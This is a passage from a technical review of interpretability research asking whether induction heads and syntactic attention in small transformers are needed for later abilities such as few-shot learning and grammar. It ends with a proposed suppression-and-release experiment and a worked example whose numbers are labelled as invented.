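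Before using this method, the researchers tried to suppress induction heads more directly. In one attempt, they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, but a 160-million-parameter model trained this way ended up with about three times as many heads scoring above 0.25 as an ordinary one. In a second attempt, they penalised attention to the positions that induction heads normally target. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still copied random sequences by attending one position away. Training kept producing ways to copy as long as copying reduced the loss.

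### Few-shot learning without the transition

The few-shot test gave five examples in each prompt and used 34 tasks that require more than finding a pattern and copying from it. In tasks with few possible answers, the right one can still appear among the examples by chance, so the researchers also ran a version in which none of the examples had the correct answer.

| Tasks | Ordinary | Masked | Ordinary, answer kept out | Masked, answer kept out |
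|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Character rules, such as capitalising (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

In the standard version, the masked model's average is about one point lower than the ordinary model's. The three sentence-level tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, account for the entire gap. On the other 31 tasks, the masked model averages about 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary model.

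The masked model is seven points ahead when the examples don't contain the answer, but that comparison is probably biased in its favour. Its accuracy on the sentiment task rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the correct label no longer appeared in the prompt, and removing useful examples shouldn't make a task easier. The masked model had probably learned to avoid repeating earlier tokens, which helps when the examples never contain the correct answer. Ordinary models tend to repeat them, and the ordinary model's accuracy on the same task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

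Word-form and translation tasks are the fairest comparison, because their answers rarely appear among the examples and both versions give nearly the same scores. The masked model did better on both kinds of task. Some of its lead may come from the ordinary model copying where it shouldn't, so the results are stronger evidence that few-shot learning survived than that it improved.

The scores are low, and the test covers only what a model of this size can do. But both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the prompt rather than just recalling facts. The masked model also developed function-vector heads, and few-shot learning again got worse when these heads were removed. It therefore developed a similar mechanism without the usual transition, although its function-vector heads may still have passed through a stage of weak prefix matching.

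Two further pairs of models, trained from other random seeds with different hardware and numerical precision, gave similar results. In the ordinary models, 8 and 9 heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 1 and 2 in the masked models. The ordinary models' gain from context peaked at step 1,600. Few-shot accuracy with the answer kept out stayed below 3% in both kinds of model until about step 3,000, then rose in both together. The masked models learned few-shot tasks at about the same time as the ordinary models without the earlier transition, although the order of events in the ordinary models was what the prerequisite hypothesis predicts. At this resolution, the results show no sign that the transition even facilitated few-shot learning.

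The result also held in a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. The masked model scored 25.2% and the standard model scored 23.0%. With the answer kept out, the masked model scored 30.3% and the standard model scored 18.4%.

### A measure that mostly recorded copying

The induction transition looked so important for learning from context in general partly because Olsson and colleagues measured the gain from context as the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. Text contains so much repetition that copying can account for most of this difference.

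When *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* restricts the measure to texts where induction could predict neither token, the ordinary model does not rise suddenly, and the masked model does at least as well. On unrestricted text, the ordinary model rises abruptly and the masked model gets worse over time. Yin and Steinhardt found a similar split in fully trained models. In most of their larger models, removing induction heads reduced this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, but removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more.

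The original measure and few-shot accuracy track different abilities, so the induction transition can cause most of the sudden change in the original measure without being a prerequisite for few-shot accuracy.

### What the masked loss still teaches

The masked model still had some induction, and its training objective favored keeping half of the circuit. Suppose A B occurred earlier in a text and A now appears again. If the next token is B, the loss excludes that position. So at every position that counts toward the loss, predicting the token that followed the current token earlier is certain to be wrong.

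A model can exploit this by finding the earlier A, attending to the token after it, and *lowering* that token's logit. The masked loss therefore rewards prefix matching but penalizes copying. The heads seem to have learned this strategy. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the masked model, six suppressed the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. This may also be why the masked model's loss was so much higher on ordinary text, where the tokens it had learned to rule out often do come next.

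The researchers partly attribute the surviving prefix matching to the tendency, described earlier, of some heads to slightly use previous-token information even before training. Both explanations could be true.

In either case, the experiment removed most copying and the abrupt transition, but not all matching. It is strong evidence that few-shot learning can develop without many strong copying heads appearing suddenly. It is much weaker evidence that few-shot learning can develop without any ability to find earlier occurrences of a token, because the masked model may have developed that ability gradually.

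A stricter variant reduced copying further. Exact matching misses near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a leading space, so the researchers also masked pairs of tokens with similar embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model). This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and left copying accuracy 89% lower than in the ordinary model. Few-shot accuracy was 10.9% in the standard version, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model, and 12.8% with the answer kept out, compared with 15.1%.

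Few-shot learning suffered under the more thorough suppression, which could support the prerequisite hypothesis. But this variant also discarded many tokens that have little to do with copying, and no control masked 52.5% of tokens at random. If few-shot learning generally required the induction transition, naming capitals and translation should also have suffered. Yet the strict model named capitals about as well as the ordinary one (29.1% against 29.6%) and was better at translation (7.9% against 4.3%).

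The masked models also relied less on a few previous-token heads. Removing the two strongest heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy on in-context tasks close to zero, but lowered accuracy less in the masked model and least in the strict one. So even the functional need for particular previous-token heads depends on what the training data reward.

### Grammar after syntactic attention

The best-known evidence that later abilities depend on an earlier transition comes from Chen and colleagues' study of BERT, in which they suppressed attention between grammatically related words. In ordinary training, this attention pattern appears abruptly, and scores on a grammar test start to rise quickly soon afterwards. Both changes happen during a steep drop in loss that lasts 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

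Their penalty is an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention that any head pays between the two. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar score |
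|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

The grammar scores of the ordinary and fully suppressed models differ by 0.07, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03, so the difference is only about twice its standard error. The difference also doesn't show whether models need the structure to learn grammar or to use grammar.

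Another possible explanation for the suppressed models' lower grammar score is that the penalty made the network worse at everything. The models with promoted attention had by far the highest loss but a normal grammar score, so a network can be much worse at predicting words without scoring lower on grammar. This makes general damage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since promoting syntactic attention may help grammar enough to offset other harm.

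Chen and colleagues also made the structure appear at different times, and grammar scores still rose sharply only after it appeared. This is better evidence than the order of events in a normal run, because unrelated changes would not be expected to shift together. But the penalty may have affected something else that both the structure and grammatical ability depend on. Grammatically related words are often close together, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Suppression may therefore have delayed grammar by discouraging attention to neighbouring words in general. A penalty on attention between nearby but unrelated words would help to distinguish this effect from dependence on the structure itself.

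After brief suppression, the structure formed earlier and was stronger. Loss and grammar improved only slightly, and the improvements were no longer significant after longer training. If grammar depended on the usual surge in syntactic attention, networks released too late to have that surge should have done badly even with their attention no longer restricted. Chen and colleagues report only limited damage to these networks. Networks released at about step 6,000, in the middle of the transition to an alternative strategy, did worst on every measure. The timing of the release seems to have mattered more than whether the network ever went through the syntactic transition.

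Across 25 ordinary BERT models with different seeds, the strength of syntactic attention didn't correlate with grammar scores. This is weak evidence on whether grammatical ability depends on the earlier transition, because all such models go through it, and syntactic attention may only need to reach a certain strength to support grammar.

Syntactic attention could also help during learning and become unnecessary later. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-2 still uses four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. They gave it sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed, and forced the four heads to attend only to the wrong noun. On a scale where 1 means the model treats the flower as the subject and 0 means it treats the bed as the subject, its average score fell from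 0.94 to 0.72, but it still usually chose the right subject. Only one of two measures showed a clearly larger effect from redirecting these heads than from redirecting random ones.

Timkey and Linzen suggest that these heads may be remnants of a scaffold from earlier in training, but other heads may equally well carry the same information. Nobody can check this in GPT-2, because its intermediate checkpoints aren't public. The two studies also can't be combined to fill in the four cells, because BERT and GPT-2 are different networks and the tests measure different aspects of grammar.

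### When models stop reading like people

A later decline may also depend on an earlier transition. People take longer to read words to which a language model assigns low probability, so researchers can measure how well a model's probabilities predict reading times. During training, this fit improves up to a point and then often gets worse, even though the model keeps improving at predicting text.

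Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that the fit tends to peak around the time induction heads and syntactic attention appear. This held in three of four collections of reading times, and across models that reached the transition after very different amounts of text. To explain it, they considered whether the new heads directly make the model's predictions less humanlike, or whether the transition changes what the model learns afterwards.

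Aoyama and Wilcox tested the first explanation by ablating heads one at a time and checking whether removing the more specialised ones improved the fit. They calculated 200 correlations across five models, five checkpoints, four collections of reading times and two kinds of specialisation. Fewer than half were significant, and they report that none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

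That last statement is hard to reconcile with their own example, a correlation of 0.70 across the 48 heads of a small Pythia model. By the usual formula, a correlation that strong would occur by chance less than once in a million tries, so it would still be clearly significant after correcting for 200 tests. A better reason to doubt the effect is that it differed between model families. Removing induction heads tended to improve the fit in the Pythia models but worsen it in the small GPT-2 models, and removing syntactic heads showed the reverse pattern. The ablations therefore do not consistently support the first explanation.

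They then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with penalties that suppressed either syntactic attention or copying. After the point where the transition would have happened, the penalised models had a better fit on average, and the decline was partly or completely absent. On one collection, the fit of models with suppressed syntactic attention levelled off or kept improving. Suppressing copying gave mixed results and worsened the final fit on some collections.

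Aoyama and Wilcox take this contrast to support their second explanation, that the transition changes later learning. However, the experiments differed in more than timing. The ablations removed one head at a time, which can fail to reveal a function that several heads share, while the penalties acted on every head at once. The penalised models also lacked the specialised attention when their fit was measured. If that attention directly makes predictions less humanlike, suppressing it would improve the fit without any change to later learning. Removing all the specialised heads at once from an ordinary trained model would have been a better comparison.

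Another possible explanation is that the penalties keep models more humanlike simply by making them weaker. Stronger suppression of syntactic attention lowered grammar scores, and the penalty on copying reduced the models' gain from context. Other researchers had already found that smaller models often fit reading times better than larger ones, and that limiting how much context a model can use improves the fit. Aoyama and Wilcox don't compare penalised and ordinary models at equal loss, a comparison that would help to test this explanation.

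If any handicap improved the fit, though, the penalty on copying should have improved it more reliably. But the penalty may not have suppressed copying very well in ordinary text. Aoyama and Wilcox applied it to repeated sequences of random tokens and confirmed that prefix matching on such sequences fell almost to zero. When *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tried a similar penalty, its model learned to avoid the pattern on random sequences but kept both the pattern and copying in natural text. The smaller gain from context suggests that Aoyama and Wilcox's penalty did affect natural text, but it's unclear how much copying remained.

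Their one-layer GPT-2 model provides stronger evidence against a special role for induction. It can't form the usual induction circuit, but its fit to reading times still declined, while a model with no attention layers showed no decline. The induction transition therefore isn't necessary for the decline, at least in small models. Syntactic attention remains a possible cause, since it doesn't require two layers and suppressing it had the more consistent effect. But the penalty used to suppress it also damaged the models' grammar, so they may have stayed more humanlike because they missed a transition or because they had learned less of the language.

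## Training runs that would separate the three kinds of need

None of the experiments described so far suppresses the previous-token role during training, lifts the suppression, and compares the result with that of an equally strong suppression of something else. A very small network would be enough for this. Singh and colleagues trained their two-layer transformer on a million sequences in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

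### The network and its task

The proposed network also has two attention-only layers with eight heads each. Each sequence contains eight pairs, each an item followed by its label, and ends by repeating one of the items as a query. The network has to give the label that followed that item. No item or label appears in more than one pair, so picking one of the eight labels at random is right 12.5% of the time. Singh and colleagues used two pairs, but with so few, even unfocused attention carries a lot of information about the preceding item.

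In every run, including the ordinary one, the second layer computes its values from the tokens' own embeddings, not from the first layer's output. Without this restriction, a network that can't look one token back could still perform induction. In A B C D, where B and D are labels, one first-layer head at D can fetch A from three places back, and another can fetch B from two places back. D's position then holds both A and its label, so a second-layer head that finds A there can output B. A researcher who looked only for attention to the previous token would find none, and might conclude that induction doesn't need the role that such attention usually fills. With the restriction, the network has to read B at B's own position.

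A head might still find that position by retrieving the earlier A's position and adding one. Singh and colleagues use rotary position embeddings, which make this harder because they change queries and keys without writing positions into the values. It may still be possible, so the researcher should also check whether suppressed networks do better than 12.5%.

### The runs

1. **Ordinary training** provides the usual onset time.
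2. **Suppression throughout** comes in two strengths, both applied to every first-layer head. *Blocking* forbids attention to the preceding token. *Spreading* takes whatever attention a head would pay to the preceding token and shares it evenly among all earlier tokens, which leaves a faint trace.
3. **Release** lifts the suppression at half, one, two and four times the usual onset, and training continues.
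4. **Ablation after learning** imposes the block on a finished ordinary network without training it further.
5. **Ablation followed by training** keeps that block in place and trains for another full budget.
6. **Supply and fade** blocks the eight heads but adds a ninth, with fixed weights, that always attends to the previous token. Once the ability has appeared, the researcher gradually fades out the ninth head.
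7. **Control suppression** blocks or spreads attention to the token three places back.

The full block should prevent the matching step from forming, as setting the first layer's output to zero did in the three-number model. The network can still learn to represent items and labels and to answer with a label from the sequence. Blocked networks therefore show how much this general preparation helps, and spread networks show whether matching can be learned from a trace, without a previous-token head.

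It is worth ablating the previous-token heads' output in two ways. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a head's output as an average plus a part that varies with the input. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with its average removes only the varying part. If only zeroing does damage, the network may have been relying on a constant that carries no information about the previous token.

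With ten seeds each, the design takes roughly 180 runs. At 40,000 updates per run, and allowing for the longer sequences, the runs would take perhaps four days on the same laptop.

### A control that is equally strong

The three-back block is a poor control on this task because it does no harm to networks that never use the pattern it blocks. A better control requires a second task on which the three-back block does as much harm as the one-back block does here. The same sequences work for this second task if the correct answer is the label three places after the queried item instead of the label right after it. Networks trained on it need the same circuit, except that their first-layer head has to look three tokens back.

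The researcher trains a separate network on each task, because in a shared network the three-back task could train the matching and copying steps for both. Both blocks are then applied to each network. The one-back block should disable the original task and leave the three-back task almost unchanged, and the three-back block should do the reverse. That result would rule out general damage to training as the main cause, just as masking random tokens served as a control for masking repeated ones.

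Xu gives an example of why a matched control matters. Removing four first-layer heads from a small model lowered its accuracy on a probe task from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four others left it at 84.7%. Without that control, we could not rule out that removing any four heads would cause a similar drop.

### Savings after release

Savings measure how much sooner an ability appears after release than in a fresh network:

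$$s = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{release}}}{T_{\text{fresh}}}$$

$T_{\text{release}}$ counts only the steps after the suppression ends, and $T_{\text{fresh}}$ is the ordinary onset time. If a fresh network takes 4,000 steps and a released one takes 1,000, savings are 75%.

Positive savings mean the network learned something useful while the role was suppressed. In the two-number model, savings are zero if neither number moves during suppression, and 85% if other training has already brought $a$ to its target. Negative savings mean the suppressed network is worse prepared than an untrained one. In *The Kinetics of Training*, savings were −119% after 600 steps without repeated passages, because induction then took more than twice as long as usual. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, could also cause negative savings if it weakens parts that are unused during suppression.

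Zero savings are the hardest result to interpret. Useful and harmful learning may have cancelled out, or the network may have learned everything except the previous-token role, which may be the slow part. To tell these apart, the researcher can switch on the ninth head at the moment of release and compare the network with a fresh one that has the ninth head from the start, so that neither has to form the role itself.

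A single network can show positive savings on some rules and negative savings on others. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then on text that avoided half of the rules, and then on the full grammar again. When they restored the full grammar soon after the network had stopped using the missing rules, the network relearned those at the upper three levels faster than a fresh network learned them, but those at the bottom level more slowly. When they restored it very late, the network relearned only the top-level rules faster. This comparison used one seed, but it is a good reason to release networks at several steps.

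Measured savings also depend on the comparison. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a language model invented facts, such as the element associated with "Myrorak", and let it partly forget them. The comparison facts had the same kinds of names and answers, and the model had seen both, but never the link between them. The model relearned the forgotten facts about 0.69 updates sooner than it learned the comparison facts, a saving equal to 18% of the updates needed for an entirely new fact. Comparing them only with new facts would have attributed to the link any savings that came from familiarity with the names and answers. In the proposed design, blocked networks serve the same purpose as Zhou's comparison facts, because they see the same sequences for as long as the spread networks do but can't learn to match.

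Zhou also found that the planned margin for a test of "no difference" was too small. The margin for treating two histories as equivalent was 0.03 on a measure of distance between models' answers, but models with the *same* history and different seeds were already 0.04 apart. A researcher who wants to report zero savings should measure how much $T_{\text{fresh}}$ varies between seeds before setting the margin.

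Released and fresh networks should start with the same optimizer state and learning-rate schedule. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients, and averages left over from suppression would affect the first steps after release. Luo and colleagues reset these averages, as did Zhou. Comparing final scores at a fixed training step also puts networks released late at a disadvantage, because they have had less time to recover. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared their BERT models exactly 50,000 steps after each release.

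A researcher can find out where the savings come from by swapping layers between networks. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found that speech models relearned a forgotten language faster than models that had never learned it. It swapped layers between the two kinds of model, briefly trained the connections on the current language so that the parts fitted together, and then measured relearning. A researcher could do the same here by putting a suppressed network's second layer on a fresh first layer.

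### What each run should show

The predictions assume a long budget and suppression that leaves no substitute for a role the network needs to run.

| Run | Functional only | Developmental only | Facilitation only | Functional and developmental | Functional and facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | usual onset | usual onset | usual onset | usual onset | usual onset |
| Suppressed throughout | never | never | late | never | late |
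| Released | positive savings | zero or negative savings | positive savings, or already learned | zero or negative savings | positive savings, or already learned |
| Ablated after learning | lost | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| Ablated, then trained | stays lost | kept | kept | stays lost | returns by another route |
| Supplied, then faded | appears, then lost | appears and stays | appears early and stays | appears, then lost | appears early, drops, may return |
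| Three-back control | near usual onset | near usual onset | near usual onset | near usual onset | near usual onset |

In the "functional and facilitation" case, a network comes to rely on the role, but a network trained without it would have found another solution. The positional bias in Yang and colleagues' linear regression networks is an example.

Only the release runs distinguish a role the network needs only for running from one it also needs for learning. The other six rows are the same in both cases.

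If ablation destroys the ability and further training doesn't restore it, the researcher should periodically lift the block to check whether the rest of the circuit is intact. In Luo and colleagues' networks, unused rules vanished from the output long before the networks lost their internal representations of them. Halving the learning rate doubled the time the output took to change but quadrupled the time until the representation decayed.

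### One head or every head?

The head that fills a given role differs between seeds, so a researcher who wants to suppress one head rather than the whole role first has to find it in an ordinary run. The researcher then trains again from the same initial weights, suppressing that head from the start. If another head takes over, the delay measures how quickly the replacement formed.

Suppressing heads one by one as they appear is unlikely to work, because other heads can keep developing the same role during training. Blocking the attention pattern in every head avoids this problem. A network with one head per layer, like the one in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, is useful for a pilot run because suppressing its only first-layer head also suppresses the role.

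A low previous-token attention score doesn't prove that the role is absent. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found that a head's attention pattern and its function can appear at different times, in either order. Early in the training of OLMo 1B, the heads that would later attend to the first token scored 0.6 for that pattern, against a threshold of 30, but removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations relative to matched controls. Previous-token heads in a Pythia model showed their pattern before their removal had any effect.

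Three checks look for the information instead of the pattern:

- Replace the item before a label and compare the first layer's output at that label. Under the full block it should be exactly the same, and any difference is a leak.
- Train a decoder to recover the preceding item from the second layer's keys. Under spreading, this shows how much of the trace survives, and whether several heads have combined to sharpen it.
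- If the decoder succeeds, replace the item and see whether the query's attention to the label changes. A decoder can recover information that the network doesn't use.

### Ways of suppressing, and what else they change

| Method | What it prevents | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clamp, including blocking and spreading | a chosen output or attention pattern, exactly | later layers receive unusual inputs, and the head loses its other jobs |
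| Attention penalty | strong use of a pattern, but not weak traces or detours | training has a second goal, which counts for more as the main loss falls |
| Frozen weights | learning in the chosen weights, but not necessarily the role | the network has less capacity, and the result depends on which weights are frozen |
| Loss masking | the reward for the ability | every part of the circuit loses training, as does anything else those tokens teach |

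Freezing weights is the method most likely to mislead. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze all of a transformer's query and key weights, which determine where heads attend, at their random starting values. The network still formed induction heads and scored 97% on a retrieval task, compared with 100% for an ordinary transformer. It could still change the inputs to the frozen weights, and so control attention indirectly. When Dong and colleagues fixed the attention patterns themselves at random values, accuracy fell to 11%. But this removed matching along with every other learned attention pattern, so it doesn't show which loss caused the drop.

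Loss masking is the best way to test whether a *later* ability needs induction, because it removes the incentive to copy without damaging any head. It is a poor way to test whether induction needs previous-token heads, because the previous-token heads and the induction heads both weakened when Wang and Murfet gave induction tokens no weight in the loss.

A clamp suits this question best, but lifting it also disturbs the network, because the second layer suddenly receives inputs it has never received before. The researcher should therefore also lift the three-back block at the same steps in the control networks and check that the original ability doesn't get worse.

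### A worked example with invented numbers

**All results in this example are invented.** The model is evaluated every 100 steps, and the onset is the first of three consecutive evaluations with at least 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues place the onset where a curve accelerates most sharply. Their method works well for curves known to contain a transition, but it would also assign an onset to a run that never learns, because every curve has a sharpest bend.

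Each seed fixes the initial weights and the data order for all of its runs. Data order matters because timing can depend on how batches are drawn as well as on what they contain. In *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD*, reusing each batch four times on average shortened the time trained networks took to leave a region of weights by 31–60%, while reusing each batch fifty times made that time 1.4 to 3.4 times as long.

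The released networks in the table trained with spread attention for 8,000 steps, then without it for up to 20,000 more. Times are in thousands of steps.

| Seed | Ordinary onset | Onset with three-back block | Onset after release | Release divided by ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5.1 | none by 20.0 | above 4.17 |
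| 5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.6 | none by 1.6 (computer failed) | above 0.36 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.46 |

No network reached 90% accuracy within 40,000 steps when its attention was blocked or spread throughout training. The slowest ordinary onset was 5,200 steps, so suppression delayed onset by a factor of at least 7.7 in every seed. The three-back block delayed it by a median of only 6%, so general damage can't explain much of the delay. Imposing the one-back block on the finished ordinary networks cut their accuracy from 99% to 13%, while the three-back block left it at 98%. These results establish that trained networks need the role to perform the task, but they don't show whether networks need it to learn the task.

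In the release runs, seeds 4 and 9 are both unfinished, but for different reasons. Seed 4 used its whole budget. Seed 9 stopped because of a fault unrelated to its progress, so it counts as still under observation until step 1,600 and then drops out. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of networks still without the ability falls to 0.7 at step 1,600. Six runs are then left, and the next two onsets bring the estimate to

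$$0.7 \times \tfrac{5}{6} = 0.58 \quad\text{at step 1,700,} \qquad 0.58 \times \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.47 \quad\text{at step 1,800.}$$

The median onset after release is therefore 1,800 steps. The ordinary median is 4,050, so median savings are 56%.

The restricted mean is much less favourable. As *SurvFM enables tabular foundation models for right-censored survival prediction* (2026) sets out, it is the area under the same curve up to a fixed horizon $\tau$:

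$$\int_0^{\tau} \hat S(t)\,dt$$

With a horizon of 20,000 steps, the restricted mean is about 3,990 steps after release and 4,200 for ordinary training, a reduction of only 5%. Half of the 3,990 comes from the estimated 12% of networks that still lack the ability after step 2,800, and the only evidence for them is seed 4. With a horizon of 5,000 steps, the reduction would be 47%. The researcher should therefore choose the horizon before seeing any results, and report the median and the share of unfinished runs along with the restricted mean.

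The ratios within seeds are easier to interpret. Seed 9 can't be classified because its ratio might be above or below 1. In eight of the other nine seeds, the model learned sooner after release than from scratch. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With only three seeds, all three would agree by chance 25% of the time.

Suppose, finally, that networks released from the full *block* had a median onset of 3,100 steps. They had no chance to learn matching, so 950 of the 2,250 steps saved after spreading are probably due to general preparation. The second layer seems to have begun learning matching from the trace, before any previous-token head could form, which would account for the other 1,300. A typical network in this example needs the previous-token role to run induction, but doesn't need a previous-token head to start learning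 it. Seed 4 may be an exception, or it may show that long suppression sometimes does lasting harm. Running more seeds with the same release step would show how common networks like seed 4 are.

A published version should give the reason each run ended. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) marks the runs that reached a limit before their target and separates final outcomes from interrupted attempts. After one run stalled, it set the same limit for every run in that group. Shortening only the stalled run would have biased the comparison.

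### The strongest sentence for each pattern of results

Each sentence in the table applies to the architecture, data and budget tested. Sentences that don't mention the control apply only if suppressing the three-back pattern had little effect.

| Pattern of results | Strongest justified sentence |
|---|---|
| The control suppression delays the ability as much as the real one | "Suppression of this strength slows training, and we can't attribute the delay to the role." |
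| Suppressing one head causes a delay, and another head takes over | "This head brought the onset forward, but the network didn't need this particular head." |
| Suppressing the role in every head delays the ability, and the checks find no substitute | "The role facilitated learning, but networks could learn and use the ability without it." |
| The ability never appears under suppression, and there are no other runs | "The ability did not appear within the budget while the role was suppressed." |
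| Ablation destroys the ability, and the control ablation doesn't | "The trained networks needed the role to run the ability." |
| Ablation destroys the ability, but it forms late under suppression | "Trained networks came to rely on the role, although others learned to do without it." |
| The ability never appears under suppression, and savings after release exceed those of blocked networks | "Networks needed the role to run the ability, but learned part of the matching step without a previous-token head." |
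| The ability never appears under suppression, and savings are within a margin of zero set in advance | "We found no sign that networks learned the rest of the circuit without the role." |
| The same, and supplying the role at release works no faster than supplying it to a fresh network | "Networks probably needed the role to learn the rest of the circuit." |
| Savings are negative | "Training without the role left networks worse prepared than untrained ones." |
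| The ability never appears under suppression, but survives when a supplied role fades out | "Networks needed the role to learn the ability within this budget, but not to run it afterwards." |
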